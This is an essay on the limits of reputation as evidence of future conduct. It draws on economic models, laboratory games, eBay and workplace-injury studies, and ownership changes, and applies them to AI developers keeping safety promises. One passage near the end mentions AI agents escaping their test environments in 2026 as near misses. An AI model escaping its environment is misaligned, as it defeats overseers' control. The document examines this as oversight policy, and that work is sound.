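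A company's conduct can therefore change while its managers and their values stay the same. It may be enough that a rival threatens its survival, that fewer people can see what it does, or that a much larger prize appears. A forecaster who watches only the record will notice none of these changes until the company has acted on them. The chain store has a spotless record of toughness right up to the last few towns. An AI company that expected one model to settle the competition for good would be close to its own last town, and its record from earlier years would be a poor guide to what it did there. (Other models, in which reputations decay or companies deliberately exploit them, add further ways for a good record to mislead.)

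### Where reputation deserves the most trust

The best argument for relying on reputation is that it doesn't require trusting anyone's character. Even a cynical company will keep a promise if enough of its future income depends on doing so, and outsiders can examine that income more easily than a chief executive's motives.

The incentive is stronger when customers buy often, because they can punish a breach sooner. Klein and Leffler add that a company selling many products has more to lose if a failure in one makes customers abandon the others. With five product lines, each earning a $1 billion premium, the company in the example would have $45 billion at stake. If those premiums also grew by 5% a year, the figure would be about $86 billion, enough to deter even the $50 billion breach. A large AI company that sells to businesses, governments and the public under one name might be in this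 position.

Reputation also gives a firm more reason to keep its word when customers talk to one another and can go elsewhere. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. For AI developers, staff may matter even more than customers because staff see conduct that customers can't. By Amodei's account, recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. If they would leave when the company dropped it, Anthropic would lose skills that are hard to replace, and they might expose the breach by telling outsiders why they left.

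A company has most reason to be careful when its name is its main asset. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*, modelled a market in which customers know a firm only by its name and its record. In the model, firms with better names tended to last longer and charged higher prices. Some firms with bad records escaped them by returning under a new name, so the incentive to be careful is weaker in industries where changing names is easy. A frontier AI developer would find this much harder, because people would still recognise its leaders, computing centres and models.

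Even in these favourable conditions, reputation protects only the promises that matter to people who can withdraw something the company needs. Business customers may leave an AI company that leaks their data but stay with one that quietly weakens its tests for catastrophic risks, especially if its models improve as a result. The company would then have a much stronger incentive to protect data than to keep testing properly. Its good record on data protection would be little help in predicting whether it would maintain its tests, unless staff, investors or governments cared enough about the tests to penalise it for weakening them.

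Klein and Leffler expected reputation to fail in some cases, most clearly that of money, which costs almost nothing to produce and offers its issuer an enormous gain from cheating. Governments generally supply money instead, although Klein and Leffler call that solution "far from costless". For ordinary goods, Shapiro's 1980 paper shows that a legal minimum standard can make reputation more effective, because a seller gains less from cutting quality when the law limits how far it can cut. The company with $9 billion at stake would again do better by keeping its word if a well-enforced standard reduced the $50 billion it could gain from a breach to $8 billion.

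## Why a good reputation can fail when the stakes rise

A company that keeps its word only to protect future income may do best by keeping the promises that are easy to keep, so that outsiders believe it when deceiving them is most profitable. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this temptation using the case of a person deciding whether to trust an adviser. The adviser may be a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge which he is only by his behaviour, so even an enemy has reason to give accurate advice for a while.

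### Honest on small matters

Suppose a decision-maker takes advice on ten questions from a man who is secretly her enemy, and after each one she learns whether he told the truth. He would gain $1 million by misleading her on any of the first nine and $100 million on the tenth. If he lied early, she would stop trusting him and he would lose his chance at the $100 million, so he tells the truth nine times, as a friend would. If she began 80% sure that he was a friend, she should still be 80% sure after nine accurate answers. If that is enough for her to follow his advice on the tenth question, she runs a 20% risk of betrayal, which his record has not reduced.

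A more suspicious listener can learn something, but not much. Say there is one small question and one large one, worth the same amounts as before. She starts at 50%, and she will follow his advice on the large question only if she is at least 75% sure of him. (She needs less confidence on the small one, and follows his advice there.) If every enemy told the truth on the small question, she would stay at 50% and ignore him on the large one, so an enemy would do better to take his $1 million at once. If every enemy lied, accurate advice would prove that the adviser was a friend, and enemies would start telling the truth. In equilibrium an enemy tells the truth a third of the time, which is just enough to raise her estimate to 75% when he does:

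$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 75\%$$

Even then, she can follow his advice on the large question only 1% of the time. A 1% chance of $100 million is worth as much to an enemy as a certain $1 million, so if she trusted him any more often, every enemy would pass the small test. A regulator faces the same problem if it gives AI companies more freedom because they file their reports on time. A company that plans to abuse that freedom will also file on time if that is enough to earn it.

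In Sobel's theory, until the enemy exploits the trust he has built, his advice is as good as a friend's, and two parties can benefit from a long arrangement without a binding contract.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model, an enemy can deceive the decision-maker only once if she always finds out afterwards. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the theory to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Honest advisers of this kind are sometimes wrong. As Mariano (2008) explains in *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*, an opportunist can therefore pass off a false prediction as an honest mistake and keep manipulating prices without the public ever fully finding him out.

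To estimate how long a dishonest forecaster could go undetected, suppose honest forecasters are right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses his forecast in the 10% of cases where lying benefits him most, so he is right 74% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he is honest, then sees one wrong forecast, should still think there is a 43% chance. The observer would need about 280 forecasts, on average, to become 95% sure that the dishonest forecaster is dishonest.

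The observer could do much better by sorting the forecasts according to how much the forecaster stood to gain. In the most profitable tenth, the dishonest forecaster is right only 20% of the time, and about four such forecasts would usually be enough to expose him. A company's average record can hide the same pattern. When a developer wrongly reports that a model lacks some dangerous ability, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the test was weak by accident or because that suited the developer. It would help to know whether the developer's errors cluster around the releases that mattered most to its income, although there may be too few such releases to tell.

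Mariano also shows that concern for reputation can distort the judgment of an agency that takes no bribes and has no conflict of interest. In her model, a credit rating agency assesses projects that investors will fund only if the rating is good. Nobody learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded, so an agency with no rivals sometimes rejects projects that its own information favours, to avoid a visible mistake. An agency with a rival needs visible successes to keep its clients, so it may approve a project even when both the public information and its own private information suggest that the project is bad.

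When an AI developer withholds a model, nobody sees the accident this may have prevented, while a rival that releases a similar model without incident can point to a success. A record of visible outcomes alone therefore tends to make the bolder company look better until something goes wrong.

A company may also be able to hide its failures. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) examines markets in which honest firms leave their records alone but opportunistic ones can delete entries. An honest firm's record grows with every sale, so after a while many of the firms with short, clean records are those that have deleted entries. If firms stay in business long enough, an opportunistic firm can lose almost all the benefit of a good reputation, even when most firms are honest.

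### How trust wears away

Unreliable evidence also weakens reputation in another, slower way. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a firm that serves one customer after another. Customers see only the firm's results, which are better on average when it is careful. The firm is either committed, and always careful, or ordinary, in which case it cares about income and would earn more from any single job by being careless. The economists proved that if the firm is ordinary, customers will almost certainly discover this eventually, in every equilibrium.

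The reasoning is easiest to follow by supposing the opposite. If an ordinary firm always behaved exactly like a committed one, and customers expected it to, its results would tell them nothing about its type. A bad result would look like bad luck and would not shake their trust. But then the firm could save itself the effort of being careful and lose nothing. An ordinary firm must therefore cut corners at least some of the time, and when it does, its results slowly give it away. (The full proof covers cases in which customers respond to results for other reasons.)

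Suppose careful work produces a good result 90% of the time and careless work 30% of the time. Customers are 99% sure that a firm is committed to careful work, and they think an ordinary firm would cut corners on one job in ten. A bad result lowers their confidence only to 98.4%. A firm with a better reputation loses less from a single lapse, so it is most tempted to cut corners when customers trust it most, though many such lapses eventually expose it.

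Levine and Fudenberg found that a patient firm can profit from imitating a committed one. The firm's reputation can still fail later, since the profitable years may come before the failure. Cripps and colleagues point out that an analyst often doesn't know how long a relationship has lasted, and that customers may care whether they come early or late in it. People who rely on an AI company today can't easily tell whether they are early or late.

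A firm can still behave well after customers learn that it is ordinary. In the economists' worked example, the firm earns 2 for a careful job and 3 for a careless one when the customer trusts it, and 1 for a careless job when the customer does not. With the percentages above, a patient firm that everyone knows is ordinary can still average as much as 1.83 by working carefully half the time, while customers trust it after a good result and usually refuse to after a bad one. The firm still has an incentive to behave fairly well, but nobody now believes that it would do so at any cost.

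The theorem depends on customers seeing results instead of conduct. If they could watch the firm work, one lapse would expose it, and a good reputation could last for ever. The theorem also depends on the firm's type being fixed. Cripps and colleagues suggested that a lasting reputation needs something to renew customers' doubt about the firm's type. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) analysed one such mechanism in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*. In their model, new management of unknown type occasionally takes over without customers noticing. Customers who have seen many lapses can't be certain that the same people are still in charge, so good conduct can win them back. If the firm is patient enough and replacements are rare enough, it can expect to do nearly as well as if it could commit to its conduct in advance, whatever its record.

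Turnover makes a company's past record less useful for predicting its behaviour. But because outsiders know this, the company has to keep proving itself, which gives it more reason to behave well than a company whose character everyone thinks is settled.

Levine (2021) gives a further reason why good conduct may last. In his model, a firm with a good reputation can find it worth protecting, while an identical firm with a bad reputation does not find it worth repairing. The first firm therefore stays honest, while the second remains stuck with its bad reputation, perhaps because of one event long ago. An outsider could correctly predict that both firms would go on as before, but would be wrong to conclude that the honest firm had better values.

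### Building trust and spending it

If customers have short memories, a firm can build up trust and spend it again and again. Imagine that each customer can see only the firm's previous job. Half of all firms are always careful, and the rest are ordinary. As in the earlier example of standard and custom products, a customer orders the custom one only if she thinks careful work is at least 50% likely. In one equilibrium, an ordinary firm behaves as follows:

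| What the customer sees | What she orders | What an ordinary firm does next |
|---|---|---|
| A careful job | The custom product | Works carelessly |
| A careless job | The custom product 44% of the time, if the firm's discount factor is 0.9 | Works carefully half the time |

An ordinary firm works carefully on only a third of its jobs, each time to win back trust that it then exploits on the next job. Customers have good reason to trust a firm whose last job was careful, because in the long run about 75% of such firms are always careful. But an ordinary firm that was careful on its last job will be careless on the next. When customers can see further back, an ordinary firm may have to behave well for longer before they trust it again, and it may lapse as soon as its last bad job has dropped out of view, which is when its record looks best.

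Credit rating agencies played a part in the subprime crisis by giving high ratings to risky mortgage securities. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) concluded that reputation can discipline these agencies, but only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings.

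Where a rating agency's income comes from can determine whether it pays to be honest. Suppose an agency rates one complex security a year, and half of these are sound. It earns $1 million for a top rating and nothing otherwise, plus $0.7 million a year from rating ordinary bonds. If it gives a bad security a top rating, there is a 10% chance that investors find out and the agency loses all its business for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future honest business is worth $10.8 million, so a false rating has an expected cost of $1.08 million, slightly more than the fee. If the fee for complex securities rises to $10 million while income from ordinary bonds stays the same, a false rating earns $10 million at an expected cost of about $5.1 million, so the agency makes more money by being dishonest.

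The temptation to issue careless ratings also changes with the economy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note that the value of a reputation depends on fees, how often rated securities default and competition for analysts. In a boom, fees are high, and careless ratings are less likely to be discovered because few securities default. Other employers may also hire away good analysts. An agency's record from quieter years may not be a good predictor of how it will behave under all these pressures at once.

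*Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, presents evidence that a rating agency doesn't always have to become stricter to recover from a loss of trust. After a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, the agency eased its standards relative to its competitors and recovered some of its business. The companies that issue these securities choose and pay the agency, and they benefit from lenient ratings. A damaged reputation can therefore push a company towards what its paying customers want, which may differ from what the public needs.

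A frontier developer could end up in the rating agency's position as its income came to depend on releasing its newest model. If most of its revenue comes from older, well-tested models, holding back a doubtful new one costs relatively little, and a scandal would put the older business at risk. If rivals make those older models obsolete within months, delay costs more and a scandal endangers less other income. The conflict of interest is also more direct than at a rating agency, because the developer tests its own product and collects the revenue if the product passes.

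On this reasoning, Google should have more reason to be careful than a company that sells only AI, because most of its money comes from advertising. But Google's advertising income gives it a reason to be careful only if a safety failure would drive away advertisers or users, which it might not. Outsiders can at least use a company's accounts to track what share of its revenue comes from models released in the past year. If that share rises, they have a reason to give less weight to promises the company kept when the share was small.

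### A good name in new hands

A good name can also outlast the people who earned it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which owners can sell their firms' names without customers knowing. He found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If customers believed that only good firms bought them, they would pay well for the services of any firm with a good name. A bad firm, which would struggle to earn a good name through its own work, would then have a strong incentive to buy one.

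The possibility of selling the name also has a benefit, because it gives an owner who is about to retire a reason to behave well until the end. Such an owner has no future customers to lose, but will get less for a damaged name if buyers can find out about the damage before they pay.

Changes of ownership or chief executive at a frontier developer are public, but smaller changes are harder to see. The people who designed a company's safety tests, or who once persuaded its managers to delay a release, may leave while its name and published policy stay the same. Anthropic's growing use of its own models for safety research is an unusual kind of personnel change. Anyone relying on a developer's record should therefore ask who made the decisions in it and whether those people still have the same authority.

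### Old products and new ones

Even if the same people are in charge, a good record with one product may give little protection with another. Hunt, a legal scholar, made this argument about rating agencies in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009). An agency that has never rated a certain kind of security has no reputation for rating it well, so it has none to lose. If it knows it can't rate the new security well, it can refuse and earn nothing, or issue ratings anyway and collect fees until the ratings prove wrong.

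Investors may buy the ratings even if they fully understand this. In Hunt's example, a high-quality rating on a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and a low-quality one costs her $500 by leading her to a worse investment. If there is a 75% chance that the agency knows what it is doing, a rating is worth $625 to her on average, so it makes sense for her to rely on new ratings in general, even though a particular one may hurt her badly.

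Hunt doubts that failure in a new product would do much harm to the agency's reputation in its old ones, although Klein and Leffler relied on this effect when they argued that a company with many products has more to lose. An investor who has trusted Moody's ratings of Johnson & Johnson's bonds for decades has little reason to stop because Moody's misjudged a complicated mortgage security. When the crisis came, Moody's lost much of its income from complex products, but its revenue from rating safer corporate bonds grew. Even a real risk to the old business may not keep an agency careful if the new one is large. By 2006, complex products brought in 54% of Moody's rating revenue.

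Hunt gives several reasons why an agency might not gain from waiting until it can rate a new product properly, even if it could then enter the market with a good reputation. Investors may refuse to buy the product without the agency's rating, leaving no market to enter later, and rivals might establish themselves first. Waiting also means giving up early income. At the 11–12% a year that Hunt considers a reasonable discount rate for Moody's, the first seven years of a steady income are worth about as much as all the years after them.

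How far the damage from a new product's failure spreads probably depends on what customers think went wrong. They have little reason to leave the company's older products if they blame a lack of skill with the new one, but they may doubt everything it sells if they conclude that it lied. A company in trouble will therefore prefer to blame a lack of skill, which is often a plausible explanation when the product is new.

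Developers reuse many of the same methods, and often the same staff, from one AI model to the next, so new models are not quite new products in Hunt's sense. But a record of safe chatbots, which mostly answer questions, is weak evidence about agents that work for days with access to other people's computers, and weaker still about systems that help design their successors. Customers who were happy with the chatbot might keep using it after an agent failed, so the developer would have less to lose from releasing a poorly tested agent than the size of its whole business suggests.

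### Conviction, dissent and law

Most of these models allow for only two types of company, one that always does the right thing and one that cares only about income. Real managers are usually somewhere in between. They may turn down a large sum on principle but give in to a larger one, or to the fear of losing everything. Conviction can keep a company honest even when honesty is no longer profitable, which a theory based on income would not predict. But managers convinced that the world will be safer if their company leads in AI could break a safety promise with a clear conscience, and the prospect of losing customers might not stop them.

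The models also represent a company as a single person. An adviser who plans to lie can keep the plan to himself, but a company usually needs many employees to go along with the lie. They can refuse, resign or talk to reporters, which makes deception riskier. Dissent has little effect, though, if the dissenters can't stop anything. Hunt cites an analyst at a rating agency who wrote in an email that her firm's model did not capture half of a deal's risk, but the firm would rate such deals anyway. For an AI company, it matters whether the people who run the safety tests can block a release or only advise against it.

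Law can change this calculation by reducing the one-time gain. Hunt proposed that an agency should have to give up its profits from rating a new product if the ratings turn out to be poor, unless it disclosed their low quality in advance. An agency that knew its ratings were bad would then have little reason to issue them without a warning. But law can also weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. At least 44 rules and forms of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to credit ratings, so some customers needed a rating whether or not they believed it, and an agency could keep their business even after losing their trust. Hunt's remedy also applies only after investors have seen how the product performed, and only if the agency still has profits to return, so it would do little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe.

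## Experiments and statistics on whether good conduct lasts

According to the models, an organization that behaves well only to protect its future business should stop behaving well as that business nears its end. Experimenters can test this by setting an end date for volunteers' dealings with each other, though they can't set one for a real company. Statisticians can look for similar patterns in the records of thousands of sellers or workplaces.

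### Games with a known last round

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a lending game for eight rounds. In each round, a lender decided whether to lend, and the borrower then either repaid or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping it, but each borrower had a small chance of being assigned payoffs that made repaying more attractive. In Kreps and Wilson's theory, ordinary borrowers should imitate these borrowers by repaying in the early rounds, then default increasingly often towards the end.

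After many repetitions the players did roughly that, except that borrowers repaid for longer and more often than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders saw a 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had created. People probably do bring such beliefs into a laboratory, but the 17% was chosen to fit the results. Other economists saw much the same behaviour when they repeated the game with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in a direction that the theory did not predict and such beliefs could not explain. The experiments therefore support the broad pattern of early reliability and late defaults better than they support any formula for when the defaults begin.

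Economists have run many more experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players know which round is last, the reasoning from the chain-store story implies that cooperation should never start. In practice, people do cooperate, and previous studies disagreed about whether experience makes them defect in earlier or later rounds.

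To resolve this, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reported a new one with 212 students. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, and the defector got 87 and the cooperator 5 in the "difficult" version.

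These payoffs determine how likely a partner must be to cooperate for a player to do better by starting with cooperation. In the easy eight-round game, suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until the partner defects. If the partner also cooperates until the other player defects, cooperating earns 408 points and always defecting earns 336, a difference of 72. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round loses 17. If these are the only two kinds of partner, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 72), or 19%. The same calculation for the other games gives the first column of figures below.

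| Game | Confidence in partner needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

The economists chose the payoffs so that two of the games would require the same confidence to cooperate, although one was twice as long. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. A longer future seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, as the reputation models assume. By the last round, almost everyone defected in all four games, including the one that began with 88% cooperation.

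Many students were erratic at first, but with experience they gradually learned to cooperate until a planned round and then defect, which made the early rounds of the longer games more cooperative. But experience also moved the planned round earlier, because a player who expects a partner to defect in round five does best by defecting in round four. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which established cooperation most often broke down shifted earlier by about one round for every ten games played.

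A rising average can hide a decline in cooperation in the final round, when defecting carries no later penalty. In one of the earlier experiments, with 14 participants, cooperation across all rounds rose from 17% in the first game to 47% in the last, while final-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Anyone who judged the players by their average conduct would have concluded that they were becoming more reliable.

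Embrey and colleagues also estimated how each student learned from experience, then simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a very long time, while in the other three games cooperation soon fell below 10%. Another simulation gave the difficult payoffs to the students from the easy eight-round game, leaving their beliefs and ways of learning unchanged. Cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, although someone who had watched only their earlier games would have judged these students very cooperative.

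Some people keep cooperating when it no longer pays. Embrey and colleagues describe an online experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Players began to defect earlier in the games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week, because about 40% of them never defected first, even when this cost them a lot. These players resemble the committed type in the economic models. The 40% figure does not indicate what share of companies are committed, because the players were individuals risking small sums, with no investors to satisfy and no rival threatening to put them out of business.

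### What a good name earns on eBay

At least fifteen studies of the auction site eBay looked for the reputation premium that the theory requires by comparing sellers with different customer ratings. Most found that good ratings helped, but highly rated sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, later avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names.

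John Swanson, a postcard dealer who co-wrote the paper, had a rating above 2,000 (the number of customers who had rated him favourably minus the number who had rated him unfavourably). He paired similar lots of old postcards and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which under one of seven new names. Over twelve weeks and 198 pairs, he sold 63% of the lots listed under his own name and 56% of the others. Allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

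The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from just below zero to almost 19%. Some of the premium may also have come from people who already knew Swanson. Customers who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on lots listed under his own name and 11% on the other lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

Even a small premium could deter a small fraud. A seller who took $15 and sent nothing would gain at most the premium that the established name earned on about a dozen sales, and Swanson usually listed dozens of items a week. But cheating would put that premium at risk only if buyers noticed complaints and reacted to them.

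In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints about each. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs, with one lot in each pair under a name that had complaints. He sold 14 of those lots and 16 of the others, and the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers suspect that most buyers never opened the page with the complaints, because the main listing showed only favourable ratings minus unfavourable ones. They also admit that they posted two complaints about one seller within a minute of each other from accounts with no history, which may have looked suspicious.

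Buyers would have had good reason to check sellers' past ratings. The researchers cite records of eBay sales from one day in February 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 favourable ratings and no earlier complaint, 0.7% of sales led to a poor or neutral rating. For similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint, the figure was 2.5%. That second rate rests on only seven cases, but the difference is larger than chance would readily explain. Among sellers with at least 500 favourable ratings, one earlier complaint made no detectable difference, and none of their 658 sales led to another. A single complaint was therefore a much better warning about sellers with short records than about those with long ones.

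### After a complaint and before an exit

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much bigger reaction to complaints. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. The difference may be partly due to what buyers could see. Resnick and colleagues report that in an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's research, the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. The studies also measured different things, because Swanson provided the same service under every name, while a seller in the market who gets a first complaint may have become careless in ways that also drive customers away.

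After the first complaint, the next ones arrived 25% faster and did less damage to sales. For a seller who had made 100 sales before the first complaint, that would mean about 80 before the next. Sellers may take less care once their perfect record is gone, as in Levine's model of firms that find a bad reputation not worth repairing. But buyers may also complain more readily once they see that someone else has, so the sellers' conduct may not have changed.

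Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving eBay than over their lifetimes, and that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. This would be expected if some sellers took advantage of a good reputation once they no longer needed it. But complaints can also drive sellers out, and a seller who is ill or running out of money may send goods late and then close. Whatever the cause, the seller's average record understated the risk to the last buyers.

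### Predicting injuries at work

Past conduct is a better guide when organizations keep doing much the same thing. For years the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used injury records to choose which workplaces to inspect. It surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. In a typical year, workplaces on its main list reported 12.8 injuries that disrupted someone's normal work per 100 full-time employees, compared with 2.3 across all private employers.

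Many of OSHA's local offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so the agency's software picked some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, treated this random selection as an experiment. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

Johnson and colleagues also tested how well they could forecast injuries. Their sample contained 16,141 listings of workplaces from 2001 to 2010. They trained a machine-learning model on half of the sample and predicted injuries for the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. The model used up to four years of injury records, inspection history, hours worked, industry, location and other facts. Among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, the predictions accounted for about 68% of the variation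 in later serious injuries.

That figure makes the track record look more informative than it was. The model predicted the number of injuries instead of the rate, and a plant with 1,000 workers will usually have more injuries than one with 50, however careful its managers are. Injury counts also vary by industry. The predictions were typically off by about 3.8 serious injuries a year, when the average workplace in the comparison group had 4.6.

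The forecasts were still useful. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections had the largest predicted benefit. Choosing those with the highest predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. Models trained on data from 2001 to 2006 were about as helpful for choosing among the 2007 to 2010 listings as models trained on the whole decade, so the relationship between past and future injuries lasted for several years.

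Employers reported these injuries themselves and had a reason to leave some out. OSHA checked a random sample of reports against the injury logs that employers had to keep, and fined those it caught misreporting. Its audits found little misreporting, although they could not catch injuries that workers never mentioned to their employers. The researchers also found no suspicious number of workplaces just below the injury rates that would have put them on a list. About 15% of the sample had no later injury data, in some cases because the workplace had closed, so the forecasts may have worked less well for businesses in serious trouble.

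The threat of inspection alone did not seem to make workplaces safer. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year. OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoffs changed from year to year. Most employers probably did not know that their risk of inspection had gone up, so they had no reason to respond.

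### When the owner or purpose changes

A workplace's injury record reflects the people who ran it and their goals, and a sale can change both. Nursing homes and hospitals are sold often enough for researchers to compare many of them before and after a sale.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied US nursing homes that private-equity firms had bought. These firms typically buy businesses partly with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. After a purchase, the homes tended to admit healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made care under the new owners look safer than it was. The economists corrected for this by using the distance between patients and nursing homes. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, so otherwise similar patients end up with different kinds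 of owner.

Going to a nursing home owned by a private-equity firm raised short-term mortality by about 11% among short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. The mortality estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it assumes that distance affected their survival only through that choice. It may not apply to long-term residents.

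Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 US hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not, and found no comparable harm. Profit margins improved more at the converted hospitals, but death rates among Medicare patients did not rise and performance on standard measures of care did not decline relative to the comparison group.

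The results may differ partly because the two changes were not equivalent. Many nursing homes were already run for profit before a private-equity firm bought them, so the purchase changed how hard the owners pressed for returns and often how much debt the business carried. A hospital that becomes for-profit may have been short of money, and new investment could offset some of the pressure to cut costs. Doctors can also see much of what a hospital does and can send patients elsewhere, while a frail nursing-home patient may be unable to judge the care or to leave.

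The difference could also come from the studies' methods. Joynt and colleagues matched hospitals on observable characteristics, so they could have missed some harm if the converted hospitals attracted healthier patients in ways the data did not capture. The studies don't show which explanation is right, so a change of owner is a reason to trust an old record less and gather new evidence, but not to assume that conduct will get worse.

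### Companies that sign public pledges

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal's *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* compared the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often and had paid more in penalties.

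This does not mean that signing made companies behave worse, since those with poor records may have had more to gain from good publicity. Large companies also have more sites for regulators to inspect, which is hard to adjust for fully. The statement set no targets that outsiders could check, so a company could sign without changing its conduct. If badly behaved companies are more eager than others to sign, a signature should slightly lower an observer's confidence.

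### Applying the results to AI developers

Some of what AI developers do is easy to count, such as how often they fix reported security flaws, suffer outages and publish test results when they release models. A company's past record on these measures should be a fair guide to the next year, provided that its staff, owners and customers stay much the same. These figures are useful to a business choosing a supplier.

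The same methods would be hard to use for forecasting whether a developer will hold back a profitable AI model. Johnson and colleagues had data on thousands of workplaces and could check each prediction against later injuries. AI developers have made few costly decisions, so a statistical model fitted to those decisions could easily reflect one company's peculiarities rather than a general pattern.

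Near misses, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment, might be the closest equivalent to workplace injuries. Several such escapes happened in 2026. If developers all logged near misses in the same way, regulators could use the logs to decide where to look first. OSHA requires employers to keep injury logs and fines those that misreport. Without similar rules for near misses, a developer that searched hard for escapes could end up with a worse record than one that barely looked. Even an accurate log would be better evidence of a developer's competence than of its willingness to give up income.

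The laboratory results are more useful for changes of incentives. The simulated students stopped cooperating when the payoffs changed, although nothing in their earlier conduct had suggested they would. A developer's payoffs could change in a similar way if a rival were about to overtake it. Outsiders can often see that coming, and they can also see a change of owners. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, the nursing-home results suggest watching the number and authority of the people who test its models, because cuts there could show up well before any accident. The stakes in the laboratory were a few dollars, so the experiments there can indicate the direction of a change in conduct but not its size.

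Secret decisions are the hardest to learn from. On eBay, researchers could count both the sales that went well and those that drew complaints, and so calculate a failure rate. Outsiders who learn that an AI company once failed to delay a release when it should have can't tell whether the company failed once in fifty such decisions or three times in four.

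## Case histories of trusted institutions under new incentives

Official inquiries sometimes reveal decisions that companies made in private. After Enron went bankrupt, and after two new Boeing airliners crashed, congressional investigators read internal emails and questioned the people who had written them. Readers of their reports can compare what outsiders knew at the time with what was happening inside the companies.

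This section covers five histories chosen because they are famous, four of them for something that went wrong. They can show how good conduct breaks down and what warning signs come first. They can't show how often trusted organizations betray trust, because few people write about organizations that keep behaving well, such as an auditor that turns away a questionable client.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

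Arthur Andersen founded his accounting firm in Chicago in 1913 and built its reputation for strictness. In the firm's favourite story about him, he refused to approve a railway's misleading accounts, told its president there was not enough money in Chicago to change his mind, and lost the client. In the 1950s and 1960s his successor, Leonard Spacek, annoyed much of the profession by campaigning for tougher accounting rules.

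An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays its fee. Andersen had this conflict of interest all through its best years. When the firm moved into consulting, it had more to gain from keeping clients happy, because it was selling advice to companies it also audited.

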